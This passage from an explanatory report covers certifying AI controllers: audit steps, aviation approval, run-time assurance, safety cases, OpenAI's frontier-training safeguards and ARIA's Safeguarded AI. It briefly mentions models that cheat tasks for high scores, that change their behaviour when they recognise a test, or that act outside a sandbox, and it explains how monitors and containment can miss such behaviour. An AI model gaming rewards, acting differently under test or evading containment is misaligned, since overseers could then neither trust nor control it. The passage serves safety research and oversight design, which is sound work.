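4. **Sort the assumptions.** Mark each one as proved, measured or merely assumed. A theorem about an idealised algorithm, such as the one for SB-TRPO, does not certify a network that the practical version produced.
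5. **Recompute the headline figure.** Put the published constants into the theorem, add up the risks over all time steps, and check the direction of each inequality. Several of the papers discussed in earlier sections contain errors that this step would catch.
6. **Run the checker again.** Use a second tool if one exists. Look for tolerances, skipped areas and grid points that are too far apart, and make sure that the arithmetic matches the deployed system.
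7. **Test the assumptions on the real system.** Compare predicted and actual motion, sensor error and delay with the limits in the proof. Concentrate on conditions in which the model is least reliable, such as contact with the ground or high speed.
8. **Attack within the stated limits.** Report the worst failure found beside the certified bound. A failure rate above the bound refutes the certificate. A large gap below it calls for a stronger attack or a tighter proof.
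9. **Attack beyond the limits.** Increase the disturbance, sensor error and delay one at a time. A system that fails just outside its certified range needs much better evidence for that range than one that degrades slowly.
10. **Read the test record separately.** Ask for the violation rate, the size of the violations, the progress made on the task and the number of independent training runs. For a policy that trained with a filter, ask for results with and without it.
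11. **Check the response to a broken assumption.** Find out which assumptions the system monitors, how much warning it gets, and whether the fail-safe has a proof of its own.
12. **Rewrite the claim.** Keep only the starting states, disturbances and time span that survived the previous steps, and list the assumptions that nobody has tested.

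## Deciding whether the evidence justifies deployment

Even a certificate that passes an audit is only a true statement about a model. Someone then has to decide whether to deploy the machine, which means judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable to impose on the people nearby.

### Certification by an authority

In aviation, "certification" means legal approval. An authority examines the whole aircraft and the process that produced it, and can impose operating limits or withdraw its approval. A mathematical certificate covers one claim and has no legal force, although a manufacturer may submit it as evidence.

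Approval of conventional flight software relies on traceability, which means that developers link each piece of code to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. Machine learning breaks this link because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) describe in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, learned functions are inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements. For example, no engineer can point to the weights in a network that implement "do not descend below 50 m".

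The main industry standard for learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set up a joint committee in 2019 and were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That description fits training better than a frozen network, which is deterministic apart from the rounding effects described earlier.

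EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2). A controller that acts without human supervision fits neither level. Until such rules are final, a manufacturer has to agree with the authority on what evidence is enough for each project.

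### Run-time assurance

With run-time assurance, less of that evidence has to concern the network. A simple monitor watches the aircraft while a complex controller, here the network, flies it. If the aircraft approaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple recovery controller. Engineers can verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller by conventional methods. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for this arrangement in aircraft. An authority still has to accept its use in a particular aircraft.

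The design resembles the backup-based filters described earlier, and the monitor's main task is to switch in time. Suppose a drone must stay above 50 m and is descending at 10 m/s. Detection and switching take half a second, during which the network still has control. If the network accelerates the drone downwards at 2 m/s², the drone falls 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s. The recovery controller can slow the descent at 2.5 m/s², so it needs another 24.2 m to stop it. With a possible altimeter error of 3 m, the monitor has to act about 32.5 m above the 50 m limit. If the drone held its speed during the delay and the altimeter were exact, 25 m would be enough, with 5 m for the delay and 20 m for recovery.

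This approach needs a limit that simple instruments can measure and a recovery that works from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. It suits an altitude floor well, but not a camera system that must recognise a vehicle on the runway, because the monitor would have to solve much of the same recognition problem.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, has flown with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. AI software first flew the aircraft in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could disengage the software, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

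The assurance here came mainly from people who could take over, and it did not require a proof that the learned policy always flies safely. The flight record adds little statistical support. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights did not all test the same program. Even if they had, 21 flights without a failure would show only that the program's failure rate was below about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence.

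### The safety case

A safety case brings such evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims by an explicit argument, and supports each with evidence. A mathematical certificate usually supports one of the smaller claims, and every assumption in the certificate becomes a further claim that needs its own evidence.

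Suppose a warehouse robot meets people on a staff walkway 1,000 times a year, and the operator will accept at most one contact with a person in 20 years, or 0.05 per year. The robot has a safety filter that is proven to stop it in time if its scanner detects the person, its brakes deliver at least 1 m/s² of deceleration, and the person moves no faster than 2 m/s. The argument is that a contact can happen only if one of these three assumptions fails. To be simple and cautious, the safety case counts every such failure as a contact.

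| Claim | Evidence | Contacts per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops in time if the assumptions hold | Proof about the filter | 0 |
| The scanner detects the person | 3,000 trials without a miss | 1 |
| The brakes are strong enough | 300,000 test stops without a weak one | 0.01 |
| Nobody moves faster than 2 m/s | 150,000 recorded crossings, none faster | 0.02 |

The proof is perfect, but the case fails because the evidence about the scanner cannot rule out one contact a year, 20 times the limit. The operator could add a pressure-sensitive mat that stops the robot when someone steps on the walkway. The brakes and fast walkers account for 0.03 of the 0.05 contacts allowed each year, which leaves 0.02, so the mat must detect at least 98% of the people the scanner misses. Showing this at 95% confidence takes 149 trials without a miss, in the conditions that make the scanner fail.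 Trials in good conditions would not reveal a shared cause of failure, such as a power cut that disables both devices.

The case now depends on four statistical bounds. If each has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. To have 95% confidence in all four together, the operator needs 98.75% confidence in each, which takes about 46% more trials.

A reviewer should first challenge the argument that the table lists every way the robot could hit someone. The table omits, for example, a person who falls from a ladder into the robot's path and a filter that has crashed. The bounds also depend on how often the robot encounters people, so they all double if the warehouse adds a night shift and the number of encounters doubles. Retraining the policy doesn't invalidate the case if the proof covers any policy behind the filter.

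No calculation can supply the limit of 0.05. With 200 robots, it permits ten contacts a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly a contact would hurt someone and how often the forklifts the robots replace hit people.

### Training runs for general-purpose models

Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that such cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation.

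For these models, developers have to start making decisions about risk before deployment, because a model in training may already run code and use tools. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

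According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation has to cover three kinds of safeguard.

- **Alignment training.** Developers check the training data and repair tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- **Containment.** Developers harden the sandbox, the restricted computing environment in which the model runs, and keep logs that nobody can alter.
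- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch known kinds of misbehaviour with few misses. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

Someone outside the team that wrote the documentation then writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. A new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, must trigger a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI is to publish its findings after a serious incident. The company was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

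The automatic pause works like run-time assurance, since the system stops unless a person confirms that it may continue. Pausing a training run is easier than pausing an aircraft, which needs a controller that can keep it flying. But a pause cannot undo what the model has already done outside its sandbox, so it protects people only if containment has held. High detection rates for known kinds of misbehaviour also do not bound how often unknown kinds go undetected.

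None of these measures is a mathematical certificate for the model. The statistical guarantee for language models discussed earlier limits the average harmfulness score on prompts like those in the test, which is much narrower than a guarantee about everything an agent might do with a computer. The people with a veto also work for the company that wants the run to finish, but the guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the documentation and require that auditors can verify it, which matters most when the auditors are independent.

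### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards guaranteed safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious three-part approach that would require a proof before a powerful AI system acts.

1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
2. A **specification** states which effects are acceptable.
3. A **verifier** checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model.

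A "gatekeeper" built from these parts lets an output through only if the proof passes. The AI itself can search for the proof, as in LLM2Cert.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, suggests limiting the probability of harm compared with doing nothing as one possible form of specification. Suppose an AI plans the next day's electricity supply. Without a new plan, the chance of a blackout is 0.2%, and a plan may add at most 0.01 percentage points, for a total of 0.21%. The gatekeeper accepts a plan with a proven risk of at most 0.205% and rejects one whose best proven bound is 0.3%, even if its true risk is below 0.21%.

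The rule that compares a plan with doing nothing limits the harm that the AI adds, but does not require the AI to prevent harm. If the grid is already failing and the chance of a blackout is 30%, the rule accepts a plan that leaves it at 30%, even though another plan might cut it to 1%.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI can do useful work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

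ARIA has since cancelled the programme's planned machine-learning phase. It explained in an interview that the director had expected to select no team, because ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the required capabilities (ARIA, 2025). Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

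According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the current focus is cybersecurity, and eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove properties of production software and hardware. ARIA dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, but existing projects in that area continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active theoretical work close to certifiable reinforcement learning, including one project on the formal certification of AI agents and another on supermartingale certificates.

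The change means that the programme will test guarantees for physical systems less than it originally planned. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so it is not evidence that such guarantees are impossible. The precedent Ammann cites also comes from software. In an earlier DARPA programme, verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Those proofs covered conventional code rather than a learned controller, and the effort required grew steeply with the size of the system.

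### Whether anyone can specify harm

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has an adequate world model. For example, whether an AI-designed drug harms people depends on human biology, how doctors prescribe it and whether patients follow the instructions. No existing model predicts all of this with a proven error bound.

Supporters can reply that a world model need not be precise. Safeguarded AI aims for models that combine ordinary probabilities with uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. A verifier can then check the worst case across every possibility the model allows, and a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens. The resulting guarantee doesn't overstate what is known, but it may be useless. If the model can only place the probability of serious harm between 0 and 30%, a gatekeeper with a limit of 0.1% has to reject the drug, and perhaps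 every other drug too.

An AI that searches hard for a good plan may also find one that meets every condition in the specification and is still harmful. If the electricity specification limits only the total time that customers spend without power, a plan could meet it by repeatedly disconnecting the same poor district. Engineers can add a fairness condition only if they notice the problem, and people may disagree about what counts as fair.

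Ammann accepts much of this. She writes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to understand and audit. The programme therefore funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and research on how affected groups could agree on acceptable risks. These tools can find omissions but can't prove that none remain.

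The stronger reply is to narrow the task. An AI that outputs only a supply schedule can affect the grid in a limited number of ways, and engineers already have good models of electrical networks. The specification for an assistant that can write anything to anyone would have to cover how people respond to its advice. However, the narrow version lacks much of what makes general-purpose AI attractive, and it improves safety only if developers choose it when less restricted systems are available. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer alternative to general-purpose chat access, but says the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available has proved false.

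Containment is an easier target for general-purpose models, and it is one of the purposes of ARIA's new cybersecurity projects. The claim "No program in this sandbox can open an outside network connection" concerns software and hardware, which engineers can model far more precisely than human welfare. Proving it would strengthen the containment part of a safety case like the one OpenAI describes, but would not cover harm from the model's answers to people outside the sandbox.
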